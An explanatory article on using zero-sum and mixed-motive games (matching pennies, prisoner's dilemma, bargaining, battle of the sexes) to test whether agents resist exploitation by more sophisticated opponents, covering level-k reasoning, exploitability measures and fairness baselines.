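# Testing whether agents resist exploitation by more sophisticated opponents: mixed-motive and zero-sum games as benchmarks

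## What the test asks, and the game theory it needs

Exploitation testing checks whether an agent, usually a computer program that chooses its own actions, loses out to an opponent that understands it better than it understands the opponent. The tester picks a game, gives the opponent some advantage, has the two play many rounds and compares their results. The agent being assessed is called the *tested agent*, and the opponent that tries to gain from its weaknesses is the *exploiter*. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) sets out the theoretical concern that an agent whose reasoning about others stops at some finite depth can be manipulated by one that reasons more deeply. The harm depends on the game, the kind of advantage and what the tested agent can do in reply. These tests use terms from game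 theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people or programs choose.

### Two payoff tables

A game has players, a set of actions for each player, and *payoffs*, the numbers each player receives for every combination of actions. Matching pennies is about the smallest game in which one player can outwit another. Two players, Even and Odd, each turn a coin to heads or tails without seeing the other's coin. Even wins one unit from Odd if the coins match and loses one unit to Odd if they differ. Even's payoff comes first in each cell.

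| | Odd: heads | Odd: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Even: heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Even: tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects, again without seeing the other's choice. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A *strategy* is a complete rule for choosing actions. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, give the standard distinction between a pure strategy, which picks one action, and a mixed strategy, which puts a probability on each. A *best response* is a strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the other player. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is always the best response, since it earns 5 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if the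 other player defects. In matching pennies, the best response depends on the other player's strategy. If Odd shows heads with probability q, Even expects 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails, so heads is better when q is above one half, tails is better when q is below it, and the two are equally good when q is exactly one half.

A pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium* when each is a best response to the other. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) ranks it as the most central solution concept in the field. The single-round prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, mutual defection, which gives each player a payoff of 1, whereas mutual cooperation would give each 3. Matching pennies also has one equilibrium, in which both players choose heads or tails with equal probability and each has an expected payoff of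 zero.

An even mix in matching pennies protects a player from exploitation because every strategy of the opponent then earns zero on average, as the arithmetic above shows. *The Social Bayesian Brain* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014) describes it as a policy that stops the other player from controlling one's expected earnings. But the even mix also wins nothing on average from a weak opponent. *Position* (2024), a critique of how researchers test social reasoning in large language models (the programs behind chatbots), gives an example from rock-paper-scissors. Common open-source models of the time played 100 rounds against an opponent that always chose rock, and they chose the three actions about equally often. That policy is the safest against an unknown opponent, but playing paper would have won every round against this one. Testers should distinguish the two abilities, since an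 agent can be hard to exploit and still be bad at exploiting others. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) traces the same distinction through the history of game-playing programs. The dominant approach in chess assumed a worst-case, faultless opponent, and some researchers then noticed that a program could earn more by using knowledge of a real player's limitations.

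In a *repeated game*, the players play the same game many times, and a strategy can depend on everything that has happened so far. Repetition mainly gives players of matching pennies data about each other's habits, but in the prisoner's dilemma it can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose that each round is followed by another with probability d, and that the partner cooperates until the first defection and defects ever after. Always cooperating then has an expected total payoff of 3/(1 − d), and defecting from the first round has one of 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperation is at least as good whenever d is one half or more. If both players know which round is the last, this argument fails, because neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the first. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits the economist Thomas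 Schelling with arguing informally in 1956 that repetition can make cooperation worthwhile, some time before this was proved.

### Zero-sum, mixed-motive and common-interest games

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, sorts games by plotting each outcome as a point, with one player's payoff on each axis. If all the points lie on a line that slopes down, the game is one of pure conflict, because any outcome that is better for one player is worse for the other. A *zero-sum game* is a game of pure conflict in which the two payoffs always add up to zero. Matching pennies is zero-sum because its only points are (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). If all the points lie on a line that slopes up, the players want the same thing and the game is one of *common interest*. Matching pennies becomes such a game if both players win a unit when the coins match and both lose one when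 they differ.

In a *mixed-motive game*, some changes in outcome help both players and others help one at the other's expense. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players gain when the payoffs move from (1, 1) to (3, 3), but a move from (0, 5) to (5, 0) helps the first player at the second's expense. Schelling used the term "mixed-motive" to describe the relationship between the players, who are partly partners and partly rivals, not confusion in either player about what it wants.

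His example has Sherlock Holmes and Moriarty on separate trains, each deciding whether to get off at the next station. The game is zero-sum if Holmes wins when they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins when they get off at the same one. It is common-interest if both win by meeting at any station, and mixed-motive if both want to meet but each prefers a different station. Game theorists call the last version the battle of the sexes.

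Test designers can easily overlook Schelling's condition that a game of pure conflict remains one only if neither player can threaten damage or offer compensation outside the payoff table. Two programs that play matching pennies but can also exchange messages and side payments are in a mixed-motive game, even though the table is zero-sum.

### Four ways to be more sophisticated

"More sophisticated" covers at least four advantages, and an exploiter may have any of them without the others.

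*Deeper modelling* means representing more layers of the other player's reasoning, such as its beliefs about one's own beliefs. The number of layers is the *depth of mentalising*.

*More search or training* means more computation, memory or practice. A player with this advantage can win without any idea of what the other player thinks. Devaine and colleagues compared human play with models that included a learner that tallies which choice tends to follow each run of n past choices. A two-action game has 2ⁿ such runs, so longer patterns soon become hard to track. Such a tally would be enough to exploit a tested agent that tries to mix evenly but avoids long repeats.

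*Private information* is knowledge of the game that the other side lacks. In the zero-sum game of Alon and colleagues, chance picks one of two payoff tables and only the row player learns which. The column player must infer the table from the row player's moves, so the row player can reveal the table by acting on that knowledge.

To *steer a learner* is to choose actions partly for their effect on what the tested agent will later believe or do. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011), a paper from 2005 that much of the later work builds on, assumes that an agent can't directly alter another's beliefs and can only change what the other observes. An exploiter that cooperates for ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and then defects steers the tested agent in this way. An agent with a fixed rule that ignores the past can't be steered, though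 it may be easy to exploit in other ways.

These advantages often occur together. A deeper model of a learner shows which evidence will influence it, and deeper modelling takes computation. So if the exploiter had both a deeper model and private information, the tester cannot tell from a bad score alone which one caused it.

### Levels of reasoning in matching pennies

Deeper modelling is the advantage with the most developed theory, and matching pennies illustrates it well. In the definitions that Devaine and colleagues use, a level-0 player tracks how often the opponent has chosen each action and responds to that, without considering the opponent's mind. A level-1 player assumes that it faces a level-0 player and tries to work out what that player now expects. A level-2 player allows for an opponent at either level, so it has to infer which level it is facing as well as what that opponent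 believes.

Suppose Odd has shown heads in six of the first ten rounds. A level-0 Even expects heads again and plays heads. A level-1 Odd, which can keep the same tally, predicts this and wins by playing tails. Odd keeps playing tails until tails outnumber heads in the tally, when Even switches to tails and Odd switches back to heads. Odd wins every round, except for ties in the tally, because Even's reliance on the tally makes it predictable. A level-2 Even that has recognised a level-1 opponent predicts tails and matches it. The simulated players in this literature also make some random errors, so actual results are less one-sided.

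Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, ran all 25 pairings of levels 0 to 4, 500 times each, and compared payoffs after 512 rounds. In "hide and seek", a game with the same structure as matching pennies, the deeper player won more at every level. Its winnings shrank as the gap in levels grew, because a player that considers more hypotheses about its opponent predicts less accurately. In the battle of the sexes, the shallower player was not worse off, and level-1 players earned their best payoffs with partners deeper than themselves. Depth may still do harm in other mixed-motive games, because in the battle of the sexes both players gain when each can predict the other, while in a game about dividing money a deeper player has much more to hide.

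Deeper reasoning may also stop helping at some point. In the simulated trades of *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, level-1 players deceived, level-2 sellers responded with broad scepticism, and level-3 players then had so little room to manoeuvre that they behaved much like level-1 players.

How well people do against a mentalising opponent can depend on whether they think they are playing against someone. In *The Social Bayesian Brain*, Devaine and colleagues had participants play the same artificial opponents in two versions of a game, one described as hide and seek against other people and the other as a choice between slot machines. The actions and feedback were identical, but participants won against the mentalising opponents in the social version and lost in the casino version, so telling an agent that it has an opponent changes the test.

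A statement that an agent "reasons at level 2" means little without a definition of level 0, because authors start counting from different places. Alon and colleagues call the player that models nobody level −1, and their level-0 player already models such a player. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), the level-0 player of rock-paper-scissors responds to the frequencies of its own past actions. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) defines a level-k player as one that best-responds to a level-(k − 1) player, and describes level 0 separately for each game. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) lists the need to specify the basic strategies in advance as a limitation of the whole approach.

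### Why a finite depth cannot include a deeper opponent

In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's framework, a level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical state of the world and treats the other player's actions as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 models of the other player. An agent of level l assigns probabilities to models of the other player at level l − 1 and below.

A level-l agent gives zero probability to opponents of level l or higher. Learning doesn't correct this, because Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs on new evidence, multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well it fits the data, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. The agent keeps choosing the best fit among lower-level opponents, however poor that fit is. In the hide-and-seek simulations of Devaine and colleagues, when two players had the same level, 2 or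 higher, each almost always took the other to be one level below itself, the highest level it could consider.

The agent cannot simply add its own level to the list, because an opponent of that level is itself modelling the agent. The agent would then need a complete model of itself inside its model of the opponent. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi liken this impossibility to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem, two results about what a formal system or a program cannot settle about itself. Raising the agent's level by one extends the list by only one level and requires much more computation. With M candidate models at each level, an agent of level l has on the order of M^l planning problems to solve, so ten models and three levels mean about a thousand.

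An agent that chooses heads or tails with equal probability in matching pennies has no model of its opponent, yet no opponent can beat it on average, however deeply that opponent reasons. Alon and colleagues' claim that shallow agents are "doomed to be manipulated" by deeper ones therefore seems too strong. It applies to agents that rely on their model of the opponent, and even these can notice when the opponent's behaviour does not fit anything they expected. Alon and colleagues acknowledge this, and their proposed defence starts from that mismatch.

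### What the tested agent can do in reply

In a zero-sum game, the tested agent has few options after such a discovery. It can fall back to its *security level*, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does, which is zero in matching pennies. It cannot make a threat in Schelling's sense, a declaration that one will do something one would rather not do when the time comes, because the agent gains whatever the exploiter loses.

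In mixed-motive games, an agent can be exploited and still earn more than it would by refusing. Suppose an exploiter in the repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperates in 40% of rounds, demands cooperation in all of them, and answers any defection by defecting for good. An agent that always cooperates earns an average of 1.2 a round, while the exploiter earns 4.2. If the agent refuses, both end up with 1. Refusing lowers the agent's payoff by 0.2 a round and the exploiter's by 3.2, so a credible threat to refuse may force better terms. Against this particular exploiter, though, an agent that counts only its own payoff would accept the 1.2.

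An agent can also be too wary. If it defects from the start against a partner who would have cooperated, both get 1 a round when they could have had 3, even though nobody has exploited the agent. This can't happen in matching pennies, because the game has no shared gain to lose.

Schelling observes that players in zero-sum games randomise so that opponents can't anticipate them, whereas a player in a mixed-motive game often wants the other side to predict its choices correctly. For example, an agent that will refuse a low offer wants the exploiter to expect the refusal, because otherwise the exploiter has no reason to offer more.

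## Deciding what counts as exploitation in each kind of game

A tester needs a baseline to judge whether an agent's payoffs show exploitation. In a zero-sum game, the natural baseline is the highest payoff a player can guarantee against any opponent. Mixed-motive games have several possible baselines, and the same result can count as exploitation under one and as a fair deal under another.

### Zero-sum games: falling short of the value

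Suppose that Even has to announce its strategy in matching pennies before Odd chooses. Even would pick the strategy whose worst result is the least bad, and that result is its security level. If Odd has to announce first, it would pick the strategy that holds Even's best reply down the most. With pure strategies it pays to move second, since whoever reveals a coin in advance loses the round. Even gets −1 by announcing first and +1 by announcing second. The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this advantage disappears once the players can announce mixed strategies. His minimax theorem covers every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions:

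max over x of (min over y of u(x, y)) = min over y of (max over x of u(x, y)) = v

Here x and y are the two players' mixed strategies, u is the first player's expected payoff, and v is the *value* of the game. The value is zero in matching pennies but can be nonzero in other games, and in a game with hidden information it has to be calculated separately.

*Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines a strategy's exploitability as the value of the game minus the strategy's worst-case payoff. Suppose Even plays heads 60% of the time in matching pennies. Odd's best response is to show tails every round, so Even wins 40% of rounds and loses 60%, for an average payoff of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Even's exploitability is therefore 0 − (−0.2) = 0.2 a round. If Even plays heads with probability p, its exploitability is |2p − 1|, which is 0 for a 50/50 mix and 1 for a player that always shows heads. A loss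 of 0.2 a round is easy to miss in a short match, because luck alone typically moves the average over 100 rounds by about 0.1 in either direction.

Programs that learn by playing against themselves usually produce a pair of strategies, one for each seat, and researchers then score the pair. *NashConv* is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other keeps the same strategy. If Even plays heads 60% of the time and Odd plays heads 70% of the time, Even averages 0.08 and could get 0.4 by always playing heads, a gain of 0.32. Odd averages −0.08 and could get 0.2 by always playing tails, a gain of 0.28. NashConv is the sum of these gains, 0.6. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) points out that NashConv can be computed without knowing the value of the game. The players' current payoffs cancel, so adding the two best-response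 payoffs, 0.4 and 0.2, gives the same result.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) and *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) instead apply "exploitability" to the pair of strategies and divide the sum by two, which gives 0.3 in this example. Even's own exploitability is still 0.2. Comparing published figures therefore requires knowing whether they refer to one strategy, the average of two or the sum, which is always twice the average.

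A single number, exploitability, is enough in a zero-sum game because the strategy that earns an opponent the most also hurts the tested agent the most. An agent with zero exploitability is therefore protected against opponents that use deeper modelling, more computation or steering. It also gives up no shared gain by playing safe. The number depends only on the agent's own strategy. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* notes that a single player's strategy can be called an equilibrium strategy in two-player zero-sum games, whereas in most other games only a whole set of strategies, one per player, can be an equilibrium.

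Match results are a poor substitute for measuring exploitability. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent with a standard learning algorithm in Leduc poker, a miniature poker game, and played it against a strategy close to equilibrium. The agent lost 0.72 a game. Its NashConv was 4.78, so a best responder would have won about 2.4 a game on average over the two seats, more than three times what the near-equilibrium strategy won. Random play had a NashConv of 4.74, so the trained agent was slightly more exploitable than a player acting at random. A near-equilibrium strategy isn't designed to target a particular opponent's weaknesses, so a respectable result against one is weak evidence that an agent is hard to exploit.

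Exploitability doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both have the same exploitability because a best responder beats them every time, even though finding the clever line might take an enormous search. The researchers suggest also measuring how much training an exploiter needs before it starts to win.

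### Why the same number fails in mixed-motive games

A tester can compute NashConv for the prisoner's dilemma too, but two players who always defect get a perfect score of zero, because mutual defection is the game's equilibrium. A low NashConv shows that the players are near some equilibrium, but not whether that equilibrium is good or which players it is good for.

In mixed-motive games, the opponent that does best for itself may also not be the one that hurts the agent most. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. Suppose the agent always goes straight. An opponent that wants to maximize its own payoff swerves, and the agent gets 4. An opponent that only wants to do damage goes straight as well, and the agent gets 0. To test the agent against the best possible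 opponent, the tester has to decide which of these two is the threat.

### Security level and mutual cooperation as baselines

The most cautious baseline is the security level, which is 1 a round in the prisoner's dilemma because a player can always defect. Using it requires no view about fairness. An agent that falls below it would have done better by ignoring its opponent, so a shortfall is hard to dismiss. But a clever exploiter can leave its victim above this level. The exploiter described earlier, which cooperated in only 40% of rounds, took 4.2 a round and left its victim with 1.2.

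The same victim scores 1.8 a round less than it would under mutual cooperation, which yields 3. This baseline captures shared gains that the players missed, but it does not identify who was responsible. When both players defect throughout, each falls 2 short, whether the agent refused a willing partner or defected because its partner would never cooperate.

It also assumes that everybody knows what cooperation is. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) defines it as play that maximises the two players' total payoff, and covers only games in which all such play divides the total in the same way. Where the division can vary, as in most bargaining, the paper treats how to divide the total as a further problem that depends on context.

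### A fair division: the Nash bargaining solution

Suppose Ann and Ben have to divide a book, a hat and a ball, which they value differently. If they can't agree, both get nothing.

| | Book | Hat | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| **Ben** | 3 | 2 | 5 |

It makes sense for Ann to have the book and Ben the ball, so they are really arguing about the hat. If Ben gets it, the payoffs are 6 for Ann and 7 for Ben. If Ann gets it, the payoffs are 9 for Ann and 5 for Ben.

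The economist John Nash proposed in 1950 that players should maximise the product of their gains over what they would get without a deal. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, write this product as (V₁ − d₁)(V₂ − d₂), where V is a player's payoff from the deal and d is that player's *disagreement value*, the payoff if bargaining fails. With both disagreement values at zero, the product is 42 if Ben gets the hat and 45 if Ann does. Giving the hat to Ann instead of Ben multiplies her payoff by 1.5 and divides his by 1.4, so she gains proportionally more than he loses.

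They can do slightly better with a lottery. Let s be the probability that Ann gets the hat. Her expected payoff is 6 + 3s and Ben's is 7 − 2s, so the product is

(6 + 3s)(7 − 2s) = 42 + 9s − 6s².

The slope of this expression, 9 − 12s, is zero at s = 3/4, so Ann should get the hat with probability 3/4. This gives her 8.25 and Ben 5.5, and the product is 45.375.

Nash did not simply pick the product. He started from four conditions that a reasonable division should meet and proved that no other rule meets all of them:

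- *Efficiency*: no other division is better for one player without being worse for the other.
- *Impartiality*: players in identical positions get the same.
- *Independence of scale*: changing the units or the zero point of a player's payoffs doesn't change the division.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: removing options that the players would not have chosen doesn't change their choice.

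We can apply the argument to the example by measuring Ann's payoffs in units of 8.25 and Ben's in units of 5.5, which makes the proposed solution (1, 1). In these units, the payoffs from any available division add up to at most 2. The total is exactly 2 whether Ann or Ben gets the hat, and about 1.8 if Ben gets all three items. If every pair of payoffs adding up to 2 or less were available, Ann and Ben would be in identical positions, so efficiency and impartiality would require (1, 1). Only some of these pairs are really available, but (1, 1) is among them, so it remains the solution. Independence of scale then lets us convert back to the original units.

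A tester who adopts this baseline has to fix the disagreement values in advance, because they affect the result. If Ben has an outside offer worth 3, the product becomes (6 + 3s)(4 − 2s) = 24 − 6s², which is largest at s = 0, so Ben now gets the hat for certain. An exploiter could therefore profit by bluffing about its outside offer, and a tester who believed the bluff would use the false value to calculate the fair result.

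Other definitions of fairness are just as respectable. The utilitarian standard maximises the sum of the payoffs and gives Ann the hat, for payoffs of 9 and 5. The egalitarian standard maximises the smaller of the two gains and gives Ann the hat with probability one fifth, so that each gets 6.6. Stastny and colleagues list which conditions each standard satisfies. The utilitarian and egalitarian standards both fail independence of scale. If Ben's numbers were three times as large, the utilitarian standard would give him all three items, while Nash's division wouldn't change. But under Nash's standard, a player can end up worse off after the available payoffs improve.

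If Ann and Ben settle on a coin toss for the hat, Ann gets 7.5 and Ben gets 6. Ann is then 0.75 short of her fair share under Nash's standard and 1.5 short under the utilitarian one, but under the egalitarian standard Ben is 0.6 short. A tester can reach any of these verdicts from the same transcript, which is a good reason to name the fair baseline before the first round.

### The payoff gap

Many testers avoid the choice by comparing the two players' payoffs, using either the difference or the ratio. The payoff gap is easy to compute, and it identifies the exploiter that takes 4.2 a round and leaves 1.2. But the gap is zero under mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation, so an agent can score perfectly by keeping both players' payoffs very low. Rewarding an agent for the gap would also change the game it is playing, since subtracting one payoff from the other makes any game zero-sum.

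The gap and the ratio also depend on which numbers the designer happened to use for the payoffs. Adding 10 to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma leaves the gap unchanged but brings the ratio close to one. Doubling every payoff doubles the gap and leaves the ratio unchanged. Neither change gives a player any reason to act differently.

Players can receive unequal payoffs without either having a complaint. If Ann gets the book and the hat and Ben gets the ball, their payoffs differ by 4. But Ben values Ann's two items at 5, the same as the ball, so he doesn't want to swap. Economists call such a division *envy-free*. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, 2025) used envy-freeness to judge fairness when language models divided items, and reported it alongside welfare and regret, the amount a player could have gained by switching strategy.

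### Ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

The baselines are easier to judge on a complete match. Over ten rounds with the payoffs used so far, the security level is 10. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Against a player that always defects, it gets 0 in the first round, while the defector gets 5. Both then defect and get 1 in each of the remaining nine rounds, so tit-for-tat ends with 9 and the defector with 14.

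Tit-for-tat scores at least 9 against any opponent. To defect against its cooperation a second time, the opponent must first cooperate, which earns tit-for-tat at least 3 in that round. Tit-for-tat therefore never falls more than one point below the security level, however long the match.

The table adds three more agents. "Coin-flipper" cooperates at random half the time, and its results are averages. The opponent's payoff is in brackets.

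| Tested agent | Against always-defect | With tit-for-tat | Loss to the exploiter | Gain with the reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 9 (14) | 30 (30) | 1 | 20 |
| Always-cooperate | 0 (50) | 30 (30) | 10 | 20 |
| Always-defect | 10 (10) | 14 (9) | 0 | 4 |
| Coin-flipper | 5 (30) | 24.25 (21.75) | 5 | 14.25 |

The last two columns are measured from the security level of 10. If a tester looked only at losses to the exploiter, always-defect would win because it can't be exploited. But it earns only 14 with a tit-for-tat partner, when cooperating would have earned it 30. Always-cooperate would tie for first place if only gains with the reciprocator counted, even though it earns nothing in ten rounds against a defector.

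A mixed-motive test therefore needs to measure both how much an agent loses to an exploiter and how much it gains with a reciprocator. These measurements correspond to the first attraction of tit-for-tat that Lerer and Peysakhovich list, which is that it avoids exploitation by defectors while benefiting from cooperation with cooperators.

Averaging the two scores requires an assumption about whom the agent will meet. Always-cooperate earns more than always-defect only when fewer than about 62% of its opponents are defectors, and a tester seldom knows what share will be. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, a 2026 study of more than 5,000 negotiation games among more than 30 language models, gives a practical reason for keeping the two scores separate. As the models became more capable, the players' joint results improved, but the stronger models also extracted more from the weaker ones,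 which a single score for joint efficiency would not have shown.

The two numbers are also incomplete. An agent that cooperates with tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth earns 32, the highest gain possible, and leaves its partner with 27. The tester can remove the incentive to defect by not revealing which round is the last, or can report the partner's payoff as well. An extortionate opponent that keeps its victim just above the security level produces no loss in the fourth column, so against such an opponent the tester should also report the victim's shortfall from a fair baseline.

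### "Unbeatable" strategies

Tit-for-tat lost to the defector by 5 points, the largest difference a single round can produce, and no opponent could have beaten it by more. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, call a strategy *essentially unbeatable* if no opponent can get further ahead of it than the largest one-round difference, over any number of rounds. This includes an opponent that is infinitely patient and knows exactly what the strategy will do.

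The proof uses the opponent's payoff minus the tested agent's in each round. In any symmetric game with two actions, meaning one where both players face the same choices and payoffs, this difference has the form f(x) − f(y), where x is the opponent's action, y is the tested agent's and f assigns a number to each action. In the prisoner's dilemma, f is 5 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Tit-for-tat repeats the opponent's previous action, so after the first round each difference is f(the opponent's current action) − f(the opponent's previous action). When the rounds are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving f(the opponent's final action) − f(tit-for-tat's first action). This total can't exceed the largest possible difference in one round. An opponent therefore can't take advantage of tit-for-tat twice without letting it win back the same amount in between.

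With three or more actions, the protection can fail. Duersch and colleagues give a game in which an opponent that cycles through actions A, B and C against tit-for-tat loses 1 point, loses another and then wins 10, so its lead grows by 8 every three rounds. Their paper *Unbeatable imitation* (2012) studies a slightly more selective rule, "imitate-if-better", which copies the opponent's last action only if the opponent earned more in that round. An opponent can build an unlimited lead over this rule if and only if the payoff differences contain a pattern like rock-paper-scissors, in which every action loses to some other action. The opponent then plays paper against rock, scissors against the copied paper, and so on, winning every round.

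A 2010 version of *Unbeatable Imitation* describes the experiment that led to the question. People played a market game against several learning programs and, on average, easily beat all of them except the one that imitated the more successful player.

This standard is useful when the concern is that an opponent will get ahead, but it measures only relative payoff. Always-defect is also essentially unbeatable in the prisoner's dilemma, so the standard can't distinguish it from tit-for-tat. The problem is worse in chicken. Suppose an agent using imitate-if-better starts by swerving and its opponent goes straight. The opponent gets 4 and the agent gets 1. The agent then copies the opponent and goes straight in every later round, as does an opponent that cares only about staying ahead. Neither scores again, so after ten rounds the score is 4 to 1. The agent is only 3 points behind, within the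 theorem's bound, but it could have guaranteed itself 10 points by swerving every time.

The results also don't cover matching pennies, which is not symmetric. If Even copies Odd's last coin, Odd can win every round after the first by alternating between heads and tails. A strategy described as "unbeatable" in a mixed-motive game may be about as exploitable as possible in a zero-sum one.

### When the players have different standards of fairness

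So far the tester has chosen the fair baseline. The players may have their own standards of fairness, and Stastny and colleagues studied what happens when those standards differ. Their simplest case is an uneven version of the battle of the sexes, in which two players each choose a Bach or a Stravinsky concert and get nothing unless they choose the same one.

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
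| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A utilitarian chooses Bach because it has the higher total payoff, while an egalitarian chooses Stravinsky because it is better for the worse-off player. A fair coin toss gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5 and maximises the Nash product. If the row player insists on Bach on utilitarian grounds and the column player insists on Stravinsky on egalitarian grounds, both get 0. This is below their security levels, the expected payoffs of 4/3 and 2/3 that they could have guaranteed themselves by randomising, even though neither has exploited the other.

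To see whether trained agents run into this, Stastny and colleagues used a generalised tit-for-tat. The agent learns a cooperative policy that maximises some standard of welfare, estimates how much its partner gains by departing from that policy, and punishes departures. In games with one obvious form of cooperation, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, separately trained agents usually cooperated when they met. In bargaining games, agents trained on the same standard did a little worse, and those trained on different standards did much worse.

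The clearest figures come from a game in which two players collect coins on a grid. Both players must step on one kind of coin together to collect it, and one of them gets a larger reward. A player can take the other kind alone. A utilitarian pair would collect only joint coins, while an inequality-averse pair would sometimes let the disadvantaged player take a solo coin. Stastny and colleagues scored results so that 0 means complete failure to cooperate and 1 means the best possible result under at least one of the two standards. Two utilitarian agents scored 0.82 and two inequality-averse agents scored 0.95, but a pair with a utilitarian agent in the first seat and an inequality-averse agent in the second scored 0.12. In many of these mixed matches, the agents treated a different idea of fairness as cheating and punished it.

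Swapping the standards between the seats gave a score of 0.92, probably because each agent then held the standard that favoured the other, so they had nothing to dispute. Different principles seem to do harm mainly when each player's principle suits its own interests.

Stastny and colleagues' remedy is an agent that accepts more than one standard. It first checks whether its partner is following another standard on its list. If so, it picks from the list again. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the standards. In the worst pairing, replacing the inequality-averse agent with this flexible one raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69. Replacing the utilitarian agent instead raised it to 0.91.

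But a flexible agent, which accepts both standards, ends up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. In the concert game, a flexible row player whose partner will only go to Stravinsky gets 2, which is better than the 0 it would get by holding out but worse than the 4 it would get if the partner gave in. An exploiter that knows the agent is flexible can pretend to have strict principles.

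Better design can't remove this trade-off entirely. Suppose each player's policy is a best response to a partner with the same standard. If the row player then follows its utilitarian policy while the column player follows its egalitarian one, the row player can't earn more than 2. Otherwise it would have had a reason to abandon the egalitarian arrangement when both players followed it. By the same reasoning, the column player can't earn more than its utilitarian payoff of 1. The two players can therefore reach (2, 1) at best, and either concert is at least as good for both of them. An agent that does better across a range of partners must fail to be a best response in at least one case, which Stastny and colleagues identify as what makes it exploitable.

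Whether the flexible row player was exploited when it got 2 also depends on the baseline. That payoff is above its security level and exactly what the egalitarian standard assigns it, but 1 less than it would get under the Nash bargaining solution. Some demands are easier to judge. Stastny and colleagues describe a version in which one concert gives the players 15 and 10 and the other gives them 1 and 11. The second has a lower total, minimum and product, and no impartial standard would select it. An agent that gives in to a demand for it loses 14 so that its opponent can gain 1. A tester can use both a stubborn opponent that insists on a defensible division and one that insists on an indefensible one.

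## Choosing the test games

How much a tester can learn depends on the game as well as the agent. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, an agent should defect however deeply it reasons, so the result doesn't measure its depth of reasoning. Seven properties matter most when choosing a game, and no common game has all of them.

### What to look for in a game

The tester should be able to calculate a baseline. Any two-player zero-sum payoff table meets this condition, because linear programming finds its value and a strategy with zero exploitability. Bargaining can meet it too. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate ten terms of a car sale, such as price, colour and warranty. Each side's payoff was a weighted sum over the terms, with randomly drawn weights, so the researchers could measure how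 far any contract was from the Nash bargaining solution. An unscripted conversation meets the condition only if the designer assigns a payoff to every possible outcome.

A test game must also let a more sophisticated player gain an advantage. Repeated matching pennies does, since a player who predicts the other's coin wins. A less obvious problem arises when different depths of reasoning lead to the same move. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* shows that this happens when players divide items. If a level-0 player claims the book, a level-1 player claims the remaining hat and ball. A level-2 player who expects that claim asks for the book, so the claims don't distinguish level 2 from level 0. In rock-paper-scissors, the repetition starts one level later. If level 0 plays rock, level 1 plays paper, level 2 plays scissors and level 3 plays rock again.

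In a mixed-motive test, the weaker side needs a way to reduce the exploiter's payoff by giving up some of its own. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of 10 units, for example, and a responder either accepts it or rejects it, which leaves both players with nothing. If the responder rejects an offer of 2, it loses 2 and the proposer loses 8. A single round of the trust game lacks this option. An investor sends money, the experimenter triples it, and a trustee decides how much to return. If the trustee keeps everything, the investor can do nothing. Matching pennies also lacks the option because it is zero-sum, so any loss to one player is a gain to the other.

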